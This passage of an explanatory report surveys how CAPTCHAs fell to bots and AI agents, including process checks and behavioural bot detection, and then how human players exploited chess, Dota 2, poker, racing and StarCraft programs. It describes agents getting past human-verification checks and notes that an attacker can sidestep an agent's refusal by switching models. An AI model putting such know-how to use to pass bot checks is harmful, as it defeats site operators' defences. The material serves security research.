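A cheat that reads the screen still changes how its user plays, so server-side detection should become more important as scanners find fewer cheats, but it still needs much improvement. *XGuardian* (2026), a study of machine-learning detection in shooters, notes that researchers had tested most earlier detectors only on small, simulated datasets, and that players' complaints suggest commercial systems miss many cheaters. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) adds that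 good research results often depend on cheats behaving consistently, for example by always snapping to the target the same way.

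## How long did each kind of CAPTCHA keep machines out?

Bots that try to open accounts on a website with a CAPTCHA have to pass for human, much as cheats that read the screen have to pass for human players. Unlike in spam filtering and fraud detection, people design the obstacle and the machine tries to get past it.

Distorted text lasted longest. Seventeen years passed between its first use and a program that could read nearly all of it. Google's image grids lasted about ten years. General-purpose AI agents still failed most logic puzzles in May 2025, but by February 2026 the best of them solved some kinds 80% to 100% of the time. These dates come from researchers' tests, and websites often kept using a puzzle for years after a program had solved it in those tests.

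### A test built on an unsolved problem

In 1997, the search engine AltaVista used the first practical CAPTCHA to stop bots from manipulating its rankings. Visitors had to type distorted text that the character-recognition software of the time couldn't read. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021), a survey of CAPTCHAs up to 2020, reports that Luis von Ahn and Manuel Blum worked with Yahoo on two successors in 2000, Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy. Gimpy showed seven distorted words, and visitors had to type at least three of them. EZ-Gimpy showed only one word, on a cluttered background.

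Von Ahn, Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford turned the idea into a general principle in 2003. The designer chooses a task that nearly everyone can do but no known program can, and a computer generates new examples of it. The test protects a site until a program can pass it, and that program also advances research because it solves an open problem in AI.

Some of the best-known CAPTCHA breaks came from advances in machine vision, but Guerar and colleagues point out that other attacks exploited flaws in a particular puzzle's design without solving the AI problem. One of them got past an image CAPTCHA called HumanAuth 92% of the time.

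Designers also can't make the task as hard as they like. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer write in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that a good CAPTCHA marks the boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent human. Distorting text more made it harder for people to read, as well as for machines. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people were 50% to 85% accurate on types that bots had solved with 85% to 100% accuracy in earlier attack studies, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), a Chinese news report.

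### When each kind broke

| Kind of CAPTCHA | In use from | First serious break | Near-complete break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 1997 | 2003: 92% on EZ-Gimpy, 33% on Gimpy | 2014: 99.8% on the hardest reCAPTCHA text |
| Image grids (reCAPTCHA v2) | 2014 | From 2016: 68–71% | 2024: 100% |
| Logic puzzles and small games | About 2010 | 2025: 40% across 20 types, by a general-purpose agent | February 2026, some types only: 80–100% |
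| Checks on mouse movement and other behaviour | 2012 | By 2020: 96% and 98% on two commercial products | None for the kind as a whole |

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik broke both Yahoo designs in 2003. Designers responded by crowding the letters together so that software couldn't tell where one ended and the next began. By 2008, Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad had broken the crowded designs used by Microsoft, Google and Yahoo. Three-dimensional lettering didn't help much either. The first attacks on three such designs succeeded 27% to 58% of the time. The original reCAPTCHA, from 2008, used words from old books that scanning software had failed to read. In 2014, software built by Google's own researchers could read its hardest text. All of these designs were variations on distorted text.

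Researchers had proposed pictures as a replacement from 2004, because recognising objects was then harder for software than recognising letters. A CAPTCHA called Asirra showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs, and visitors had to sort all of them correctly. An early attack program was right about 82.7% of individual photographs, but it passed the whole test only 10.3% of the time, close to what one would expect if its errors were independent:

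0.827¹² ≈ 10%

At 95% accuracy per photograph, the same formula gives 54%, and at 99% it gives 89%. A puzzle that needs many correct answers can therefore look secure for years and then fail quickly after a fairly small improvement in the software.

Google's image grids ask visitors to click every square that contains an object such as a bus or a crosswalk. Plesner and colleagues give 68% to 71% as the best earlier results, although Guerar and colleagues list another study that reached 79% on the newer version of the grids and 88% on the older one. The 100% in 2024 means that the bot eventually got through, often after several challenges. The median was 9 challenges in one set-up and 13 in another, but people needed about as many.

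Logic puzzles require more than recognition. A visitor might have to add up dice, rotate an object or match icons. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, by Teoh, Lin and colleagues, describes how CAPTCHA companies could also easily switch to another type of puzzle, which was effective because attackers usually trained a program to solve only one type. In August 2025, the same researchers reported on a solver built on a general-purpose vision model, which needed no adaptation to new types. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. Over 30 days, it also solved 70.6% of previously unseen puzzles that the researchers obtained from services where people solve CAPTCHAs for money. Switching types therefore does little to stop a solver like this.

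### From a laboratory break to the end of practical use

For Guerar and colleagues, a CAPTCHA is highly secure only if programs pass less than 0.01% of the time and attackers can't simply hand the puzzle to a person. The first figure is so low because a bot can try again. If it passes with probability p on each attempt, its chance of getting in at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Mori and Malik's program solved Gimpy 33% of the time. At that rate, a bot has a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. At a 0.01% success rate, it needs nearly 7,000 attempts for a 50% chance, so the site's operators have plenty of time to notice.

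By that standard, distorted text stopped keeping machines out in 2003, but some sites still use it. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites and sorted them into 18 types. In six of the types, the visitor has to read characters, according to *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

An old puzzle can still be worth having because many bots are simple scripts, and their owners may not have a solver or want to pay for one. Attackers with some money never had to wait for researchers to break a puzzle, because they could forward it to workers who typed in the answer for a small sum. For these attackers, a CAPTCHA always added a cost to each new account, and a solving program made a difference only once it was cheaper than the workers.

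None of these studies measured how many more bots a site would admit without the puzzle. The years in the table show when a program could solve each puzzle. In practice, the puzzles probably kept bots out for longer than that, and they may never have stopped working against the simplest ones.

Sites also have to provide an alternative for people who can't see the puzzle, usually a recording to transcribe. One program passed the 2017 audio version of reCAPTCHA 85% of the time, seven years before anyone reported a 100% pass rate on the image version.

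### General-purpose agents on the older puzzles

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested *agents*, AI models that see a web page and can click, drag and type. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) was the first broad test, with 225 puzzles of 20 types, including jigsaws, sliders and icons to click in a given order. It left out distorted text and plain image classification because simple programs could already solve them.

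People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, while agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25% and one using GPT-4o solved 5.7%. Each agent tried each type of puzzle only once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so the o3 agent probably solved 8 of 20 puzzles. With so few attempts, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 64%, which is still far below the human rate.

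Nine months later, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one of these types, in which the visitor clicks on a named animal. Leading models also solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two tiles to complete a line. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report these results in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* and explain that such puzzles break down into short steps. Once an agent has read the grid correctly, it can try each possible swap in turn and check the result.

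In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on 4,000 freshly made puzzles of the same 20 types. People solved 94.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and GPT-5.4 49.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 40%, because the agents now had to give exact screen positions for every click, without software that listed the buttons for them. The human score comes from only two people.

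The averages combine very different results for different types. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93.5% of the Bingo puzzles and GPT-5.4 only 20%. No system got more than 22.5% of the dice sums right, while people got 83%. None exceeded 12.5% on a type where the visitor must select every correct square in a grid. One wrong square fails the puzzle, as one wrong photograph did in Asirra. In October, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that exact counting, precise geometry and carrying out steps in order still caused many of the failures.

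Small models can do nearly as well after special training, which affects the price of an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters, raising its score from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone can download the model, which is probably far smaller than the leading ones. It scored 51% on Open CaptchaWorld, which has since grown to 463 puzzles. *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes another trained solver, which reached 71% on real-world examples in May.

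### Puzzles designed to defeat agents

After agents became able to solve the older logic puzzles, Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types around things that agents did badly. For example, some puzzles use shapes that are visible only while they move, and others require the visitor to follow a path or judge which of several layers is at the back. In February 2026, people solved 98.8% of these puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and the other five models solved between 0.9% and 3.2%.

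The gap is large partly because of how the researchers selected the CAPTCHA types. They tried each candidate type on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the examples and people solved more than 90%, which excluded types that agents could already handle. An early result also suggested that the gap would close sooner for some types than for others. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60% of the puzzles in one jigsaw type, while every other model scored zero.

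The researchers argue that the cost of failed attempts would ruin an attacker. That seems right for GPT-5.2, whose test cost $3,122, or more than $100 for each puzzle solved. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the puzzles for $6.50 in total, or about $1.50 per success at most. A bot with that success rate needs about 22 attempts for an even chance of getting in, so the protection depends on the site stopping it before then.

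GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and developers have released several generations of models since, so the 5.9% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. It shows that designers could reopen the gap between humans and machines in early 2026, but not how long that gap lasted.

### Checking how the agent reached the answer

A site can also check how the visitor reached the answer. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in June 2026 with ten types of puzzle. They first ran the puzzles on clean pages, then added distracting content around them, and then made the puzzles harder. In a fourth version, the agent had to give the right answer and leave a plausible record of clicks, drags and intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage solved by the five strongest models.

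| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Only five types had a harder version and only eight had a process check, so the columns cover different puzzles. That hardly affects the comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88% on the same eight types without the check. It usually found the right answer but entered it in a way that the check rejected. Four of the five models read every example of distorted text.

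Four months later, members of the same group tested newer models in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026). This time they combined the process check with cluttered pages and, where available, harder puzzles. With one existing package of agent software, GPT-5.4 solved 11.1% and GPT-5.5, released only about a month later, solved 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% and Opus 4.8 solved 61.1%.

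The software around the model also made a large difference. With the researchers' own package, GPT-5.5 reached 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 42.2% to 76.7%, though Opus 4.6 did slightly worse. The best score rose from 45% in June to 80%, but this is only a rough measure of progress because the settings differed. The later test was, if anything, harder. Process checks of this kind therefore seem to have lost much of their value within months.

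These checks were still simulated. The test applied published rules to a record of the agent's actions, whereas a commercial service keeps its rules secret and can change them when it detects an attack.

### The web game that GPT-6 Astra completed

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleared all 48 levels of a web game called "I'm Not a Robot" and received the game's "human certificate". Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) reports that Sharif Shamim, an OpenAI developer, announced the result. It gives the date as 8 September, but Lausson's *« I'm Not a Robot »* (2026) had already reported the result on 7 September, three days after the model's release.

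Neal Agarwal, an independent developer, made the game for entertainment. Some levels resemble real CAPTCHAs, with distorted letters or traffic lights. Others, according to 爱范儿, require the player to draw a perfect circle, park a car or break up with a girlfriend. But news reports tended to treat the game as a security system. Financial News wrote that sites use most of these tests, and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Defeats CAPTCHA, Undermining Web Security*, called the game a widely used CAPTCHA test.

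A deployed CAPTCHA can limit attempts, compare a visitor with millions of others and turn away someone whose answers are all correct. A game doesn't need these defenses, because nobody loses anything when a bot wins. The reports also don't include the number of attempts Astra needed or the time it took, so there is no success rate to compare with the benchmark scores.

The result does show that one general model could handle drawing, driving and conversation as well as image recognition, so a site can no longer expect a task to stop an agent just because the task is unfamiliar. As recently as 2024, Plesner and colleagues suggested that the abstract puzzles of the ARC test might make good CAPTCHAs.

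### Browser history, behaviour and proof of identity

Google began to rely less on puzzles in 2014, the year its researchers broke distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Its new version of reCAPTCHA asked visitors to tick a box saying "I'm not a robot". In the background, it checked mouse movements, cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning browser) and other details, and it showed the image grid only if the visitor seemed suspicious. A 2017 version removed the box, and the later reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor a risk score without showing a puzzle.

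Plesner and colleagues saw the effect of these background checks in their experiment. In one series of trials, their bot passed 20 times with a moderate number of challenges each time. On the next run, the service kept presenting new challenges, and the researchers gave up after about 200. The bot was as good at the images as before, so the service had detected it from something other than its answers. The researchers also found evidence that the service relies heavily on cookies and browsing history.

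Researchers have also beaten CAPTCHAs that check behaviour. By 2020, they had passed GeeTest and Netease, two commercial sliders that check how the visitor moves the mouse, 96% and 98% of the time. Guerar and colleagues found no successful attacks on CAPTCHAs that ask people to tilt or move their phones, but also no studies of how secure these were.

Current agents still behave quite differently from people unless someone disguises them. They click with perfect precision, react at suspiciously regular intervals and type at an even pace without correcting anything. According to Song and colleagues, *FP-Agent* (2026) found this behaviour more revealing than the browser's technical details. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) found that touch behaviour alone can distinguish agents from people.

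Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five detection systems that work without showing visitors a puzzle. Each faced 150 sessions, divided equally between simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the bots, and those that looked at behaviour did better than those that looked mainly at the device. Roundtable sells the system that came first. The benchmark didn't measure how often the systems flagged real people as bots, and it ran the bots with default settings, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

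One competitor, hCaptcha, scored high partly because many agents refused to attempt a CAPTCHA. Most agents could solve the puzzles easily when they tried. When agents refused, the AI developers' rules protected the site, and an attacker can avoid those rules by using a different model.

After the Astra result, 雷峰网's *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*, another Chinese report, said defences were moving towards checks of identity and permission. For example, a site might ask for a verified account instead of testing what the visitor can do. Better puzzle-solving doesn't help a bot pass such a check, but a stolen or rented account does. The fraud figures show how often criminals obtain such accounts.

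These methods also burden ordinary visitors more. Behavioural data can reveal a person's age group and gender, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, moved away from reCAPTCHA because of privacy concerns. People with little browsing history or no suitable credentials may be locked out. To let them in, many sites that use reCAPTCHA v3 fall back on the image grids, which bots have been able to solve since 2024.

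## How long do players' exploits work against game-playing programs?

The developers of a game-playing program know within minutes whether it has lost, whereas a payment company may wait months for a disputed charge. The developers also usually have a record of every move. Some exploits have therefore stopped working quickly. A poker program could repair a weakness overnight in 2017, and in 2021 a racing program took no more than 111 days to overcome the faults that had made it lose a match. But patient play against chess programs kept working from the 1990s until about 2003. Several other exploits have no known end date because the developers ended the project before anyone tested a repair.

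### Playing beyond a chess program's horizon

Chess programs of the 1990s tried each possible move, each reply to it, and so on to a limited depth. They then scored the resulting positions with rough rules, such as counting the pieces. Anything later lay beyond the program's *horizon*. If a program looked ten plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), an attack that needed 16 plies to break through didn't affect its choice of move until the attack was well under way.

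*Anti-computer play* took advantage of this. Players kept the position closed, with pawns blocking each other, and built an advantage slowly. They avoided exchanging pieces, because a program can look further ahead when it has fewer moves to examine. Some began with odd moves to take the program out of its *opening book*, a stored collection of known openings.

Avoiding a program's stored opening moves didn't help much. In 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov tried unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue, including one in which White starts by moving the queen's pawn one square. He lost the match and later wrote that playing this way hadn't suited his own style either.

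Closed positions worked better. In Bahrain in October 2002, Vladimir Kramnik beat the program Deep Fritz in two games in a row with slow, careful play. He then lost one game through a blunder and another after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which is risky against a program that defends well. The match ended 4–4. Kasparov beat another version of Fritz in a closed position in 2003 and also drew that match.

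Chess programs won decisive matches against top players in 2005 and, against Kramnik, in 2006. There has been no major match on even terms since, so the estimate of when players' exploits stopped working rests on few games. Anti-computer play still worked occasionally in fast games. In a three-minute online game in 2008, Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, one of the best programs of the time, by locking the position and waiting for the program to make a mistake.

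Faster computers alone extended the horizon slowly. A chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking one ply further multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Programs can skip lines that wouldn't change their choice, which at best reduces the factor to √35, or about 6. A computer that is 1,000 times as fast therefore gains:

log 1,000 ÷ log 6 ≈ 3.9 plies

That is about two moves by each player. Programmers also made the search more selective, so it followed the most important lines much further, and improved the rules for scoring positions. Together, these changes probably ended anti-computer play for the best players. Machine learning can't have been the cause, because programs that judge long-term prospects with neural networks came about a decade later.

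### A game designed to favour people

After Kasparov's defeat, the computer engineer Omar Syed designed a game that would be hard for programs and easy for people to learn. He published the rules of *Arimaa* in 2002. People can play it with an ordinary chess set, but each turn consists of up to four steps, which gives so many possible turns that a program can't search far ahead. Players also arrange their own 16 pieces at the start. They can do so in

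16! ÷ (8! × 2! × 2! × 2!) = 64,864,800

ways, which makes an opening book nearly useless.

Syed offered $10,000 to the first Arimaa program that could beat three top players, each over three games, on standard hardware. David Wu's program won the prize in 2015 with seven wins and two losses. The rules had favoured the best human players for 13 years. The gap might have closed sooner if more programmers had worked on it, but $10,000 is a small reward for years of work and Arimaa was never nearly as popular as chess.

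### What self-play leaves out

Many newer programs learn by *self-play*, or playing against copies of themselves. After each batch of games, training makes the choices that led to wins more likely and those that led to losses less likely. The improved program then plays the next batch, so its opponent improves along with it. Self-play can produce far more games than people could play, but the program learns to respond only to what its copies do.

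*AlphaStar* (2019), a post by Google's AI company DeepMind about its StarCraft II program, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain a drawback of training each version of a program only against its predecessor. If one version prefers rock, the next learns to prefer paper, the next scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the program makes no progress. The usual remedy is to include older versions among the opponents.

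Training against older versions of itself doesn't prepare a program for a strategy that no version has tried. If a plan requires ten unusual choices in a row, and the program makes each of them one time in ten, it will complete the plan on average once in ten billion attempts. The incomplete attempts mostly lose, so training makes even the first step rarer. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. It plays worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so it tends to give them up.

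Some situations arise only if the opponent helps create them. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) calls this the exposure problem. A racing program can practise a slingshot pass, in which a car gathers speed in the low-pressure air behind a rival, only if a rival is ahead of it on a long straight. If that rival always keeps to the right during training, the program learns to pass only on the left, and a human driver can block it by driving on the left. Similarly, amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs by using a circular formation of stones that rarely comes up in self-play.

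### Tricks against the Dota 2 programs

In August 2017, OpenAI brought a self-play program to The International, the main tournament of the battle game Dota 2. The program played a one-on-one version of the game. On Monday 7 August, a professional known as Pajkatt won a game against it by buying a magic wand early, which let him restore his health during a fight. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the program was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but had never faced an early wand.

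OpenAI's engineers had given the program a few dozen combinations of items to practise with, and they now added Pajkatt's. By Wednesday, the program was good enough to beat a top player 10–0. On Thursday another professional, Sumail, noticed that it cast some of its attacks from where he couldn't see it. An attack from out of sight doesn't charge the opponent's wand, a rule the engineers hadn't known. Three days of further training had apparently taught the program to counter wands, but Pajkatt didn't play it again with the same items, so the fix wasn't fully tested.

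Retraining also caused a temporary problem. Wednesday's version lost a lot of health at the start of each game because it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking. The engineers used Monday's version for the opening minutes until the program had learned to counter the bait through further self-play.

The program then faced anybody at the event who wanted to try. In more than 1,000 games, players found three kinds of exploit:

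- They attracted the program's computer-controlled soldiers as soon as these appeared and led dozens of them around the map. Without the soldiers' support, one of the program's towers eventually fell.
- They bought two items that made them faster than the program at the start, killed it early, and used the advantage to kill it again.
- Very skilled players killed it at the start by landing three to five attacks in quick succession.

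OpenAI described all of this on 16 August, five days after the program beat a former world champion on stage. It expected the fixes to resemble the one for the wand, but the team was already turning to the full five-on-five game. We therefore know when players found these exploits, but not how long they worked.

The team version, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Its developers then tested whether unusual play could beat it consistently. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that 3,193 teams played it 7,257 times between 18 and 21 April. It won 99.4% of the games, and 29 teams won the other 42.

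People had abandoned 3,140 of the games the program won, some before play began. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, which is still 99.0%. But the average team played only two or three games, which is little time to discover a weakness and practise using it. The program's 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams must have beaten it more than once, and an exploit may well have existed.

OpenAI Five probably had fewer weaknesses than the 2017 program because its training was more varied. It played a fifth of its practice games against older versions of itself, and the developers randomised which characters and items appeared. The contest was also narrower than ordinary Dota 2, with only 17 of the game's 117 characters and some items removed. Training ended on 22 April, the day after the public games. A new program trained that May and June won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI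 Five, but that doesn't show whether the 29 teams could have beaten the new program the same way.

### A poker program that made repairs at night

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of poker against four top professionals in Pittsburgh over 20 days, and won. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players can bet any amount they have. It has too many possible sequences of bets to work out a response to each in advance, so Libratus began with a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified game with only certain bet sizes.

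Such a program has to decide what to do when somebody bets an amount that isn't in the blueprint. The simplest answer is to treat it as the nearest amount that is, but a good player can exploit that. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the blueprint covers bets of 100 and 200. To call a bet, the program needs at least this chance of winning:

chance needed = bet ÷ (pot + 2 × bet)

If the pot holds 100 chips, a player who calls a bet of 100 must win 100 ÷ 300 = 33% of the time to break even. For a bet of 140, the figure is 140 ÷ 380 = 37%. A program that treats 140 as 100 will call with a hand that wins 35% of the time. It gains 240 chips when it wins and loses 140 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 7 chips. An opponent who discovers this can bet 140 repeatedly.

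Libratus had two protections. Later in a hand, or sooner if the pot was large, it calculated a new strategy for the rest of the hand that accounted for the opponent's exact bet. Early in a hand it still relied on the blueprint, so the nightly repairs mattered there. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Libratus was developed, the program analysed the professionals' bet sizes to find possible holes in the blueprint, then added the missing bets and calculated strategies for them. Calculating everything beforehand would have been impossible, but the opponents' actual bets showed which gaps were worth filling, according to HPCwire's *CMU Paper Reveals Libratus Winning Poker Strategy* (2017).

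Libratus could identify what to repair from the exploit itself, without anyone diagnosing the fault first. A bet size could stop working within about a day if Libratus chose it for that night's calculations. The professionals could look for another, but they had little time to profit from each discovery. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, which made it harder to study.

Most poker programs that adapt during a match look for mistakes in their opponent's play. Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's two developers, pointed out that this creates new weaknesses, because the opponent can change strategy and exploit the adjustment. Libratus used the professionals' bets only to improve its own strategy, so a player couldn't easily mislead it by faking a bad habit.

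### From defeat to victory in 111 days

The best-documented repair is to GT Sophy, Sony's racing program. On 2 July 2021, four copies of it raced against four of the world's best players of Gran Turismo, a realistic driving game. The human players won 86 points to 70. On 21 October, they raced an improved version on the same three tracks with the same cars and lost 104 to 52.

GT Sophy won the first two races in July and could drive a faster solo lap than its opponents, but it lost the match in the third race, which counted double. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults.

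One car spun off the track because it used two networks, one for driving alone and one for traffic. It switched from the faster network to the more cautious one mid-corner, and the cautious one couldn't handle the speed. The developers replaced both with a single, deeper network, which took longer to train but was eventually just as fast.

GT Sophy also slowed down unnecessarily when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead. It had seldom been in that situation in training, and it relied too much on an input that indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres. The developers removed the input, added practice at catching up from those distances, and wrote a test to detect the slowing.

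The last fault appeared in a race against the driver Tomoaki Yamanaka. A GT Sophy car passed him on the final lap, but when he attacked again, it braked and let him through. Its practice opponents had been too weak to retake the position after being overtaken, so it had hardly any experience of defending. The developers trained better opponents and added a test that imitated Yamanaka's pass.

In October, a GT Sophy car passed Yamanaka at almost the same place and kept the lead. The repairs therefore took at most 111 days, and they may have worked before the rematch. But in July the drivers had mostly raced well against a program with faults, rather than repeatedly using one trick, and in October they had only three races to look for new weaknesses.

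Wurman and colleagues thought in 2022 that racing with real driverless cars was still several years away. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. The drone hadn't previously lost to the same pilots on the same course, so its win doesn't show how long it takes to fix a weakness that human players exploit.

### AlphaStar's unfinished contest

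In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II 5–0 each. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, won a rematch broadcast live on 24 January 2019.

The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* describes how MaNa beat AlphaStar by repeating one exploit. When AlphaStar sent a large army towards his base, MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began to do minor damage. AlphaStar turned its whole army round. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away, and when it set out again, he brought them back. He repeated this until he had built an army strong enough to win. A person would probably have left a few defenders at home after the first or second time, but AlphaStar didn't learn during a game.

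It isn't clear that the December versions had the same weakness. In a January post, also titled *AlphaStar*, DeepMind explained that MaNa had beaten a prototype trained for only seven days. Unlike the earlier versions, the prototype had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most, but couldn't rule out that the program had always had such flaws and that MaNa needed six games to find one.

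From July 2019, newer versions played anonymously against people on the game's European servers. Players who recognised the program published recordings in which it trapped itself with its own buildings, crowded its army into narrow passages and stuck with tactics that weren't working. Korzekwa thought these flaws resembled the one that MaNa had exploited.

DeepMind had meanwhile begun training *exploiters* alongside the main programs, to expose their weaknesses by beating them. In a smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main programs' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The exploiters aimed at the current main programs also won less often as training went on, which suggests that they were running out of weaknesses. People may still have found weaknesses that the exploiters missed, because the exploiters learned from the same recorded games as the main programs and by similar methods.

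After 44 days of training, the final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. But the test made it hard for anyone to use an exploit twice. The server chose the opponents, who didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar. After some players noticed three accounts with the same number of games, DeepMind began switching accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure how well people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly.

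DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete in October 2019, although AlphaStar hadn't beaten the world's best player. Dave Churchill, who researches game-playing AI at Memorial University of Newfoundland, disagreed, saying AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. MaNa also said he could still spot weaknesses. He never had a public rematch against the final version, so nobody knows whether his tactic would have worked again.

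### How many extra pieces does a strong player need?

Anti-computer play no longer works in chess, but a handicap can still give people a chance. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by self-play, has versions that start without some of their pieces. Their results give a rough measure of how much material makes up for a difference in skill.

Chess players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating. Strong club players have around 2,000, many grandmasters 2,500 to 2,600, and nobody has gone much above 2,880. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, with a draw counting as half a point:

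expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela played 31 slow games without one of its rooks, against people with an average rating of 2,166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 71%. The formula predicts that score for a player rated 155 points above their opponents, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2,321.

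The table also includes a 2024 match from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and a contest from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The last column gives the approximate rating at which a person would score 50%.

| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | One grandmaster | 14, 2, 2 | Not estimated |
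| A knight | 90 min + 30 s a move | Two players | 2, 0, 0 | 2,600 |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 17 players | 18, 8, 5 | 2,400 |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s a move | Mostly young players | 1, 3, 1 | 2,000 |
| A rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,900 |
| Its queen, against a player without one knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Masters and grandmasters | Over 400 games; one opponent came out ahead | 2,600 |

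In slow games against Leela, a very strong grandmaster needs about an extra knight for an even match, and an international master, one level below grandmaster, needs an extra rook. Without a handicap, Leela is stronger than any person, so playing without a rook lowers its rating by at least 480 points and probably many more.

The break-even ratings for one and two knights are uncertain because they depend partly on the organisers' judgement. The organisers' estimate for two knights is higher than the five games alone would suggest, because several opponents were 12 or 13 years old and probably better than their ratings. The rook estimate is also above the measured 2,321, for similar reasons.

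The opponent's thinking time affects the result almost as much as material does. When Leela plays without a rook, its break-even rating is about 500 points higher if its opponents have three minutes instead of 90 minutes. It usually wins by making the position so complicated that a person eventually overlooks something. Everyone in Jerusalem who beat it with an extra rook played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

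The handicap that people need has also changed as the developers improved these versions. They trained special networks for handicap games and upgraded the search in February 2025. In games with a large handicap, players found one repeatable trick. They could draw by repeating moves, which Leela generally allowed while it was still far behind.

In early 2026, the organisers offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 games against Leela playing without its queen. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, had a losing score on his first day but finished ahead by 20 points to 14. He said it helped that he had played many one-minute games against a version of Leela that starts without a queen.

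## Why can people still beat superhuman Go programs?

The best chess players now need extra pieces to have a chance against the strongest programs. In Go, a strong amateur has beaten a superhuman program from an even start by surrounding a ring of its stones that the program wrongly evaluated as safe. A computer program found this weakness in 2022, and people copied the method. Retraining soon stopped the original attack, but new versions of the attack still beat the program KataGo in 2024, and it is not known whether they work against its latest networks. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo in July 2026, but he had a head start and didn't use the ring attack.

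### How a ring of stones dies

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty crossing next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

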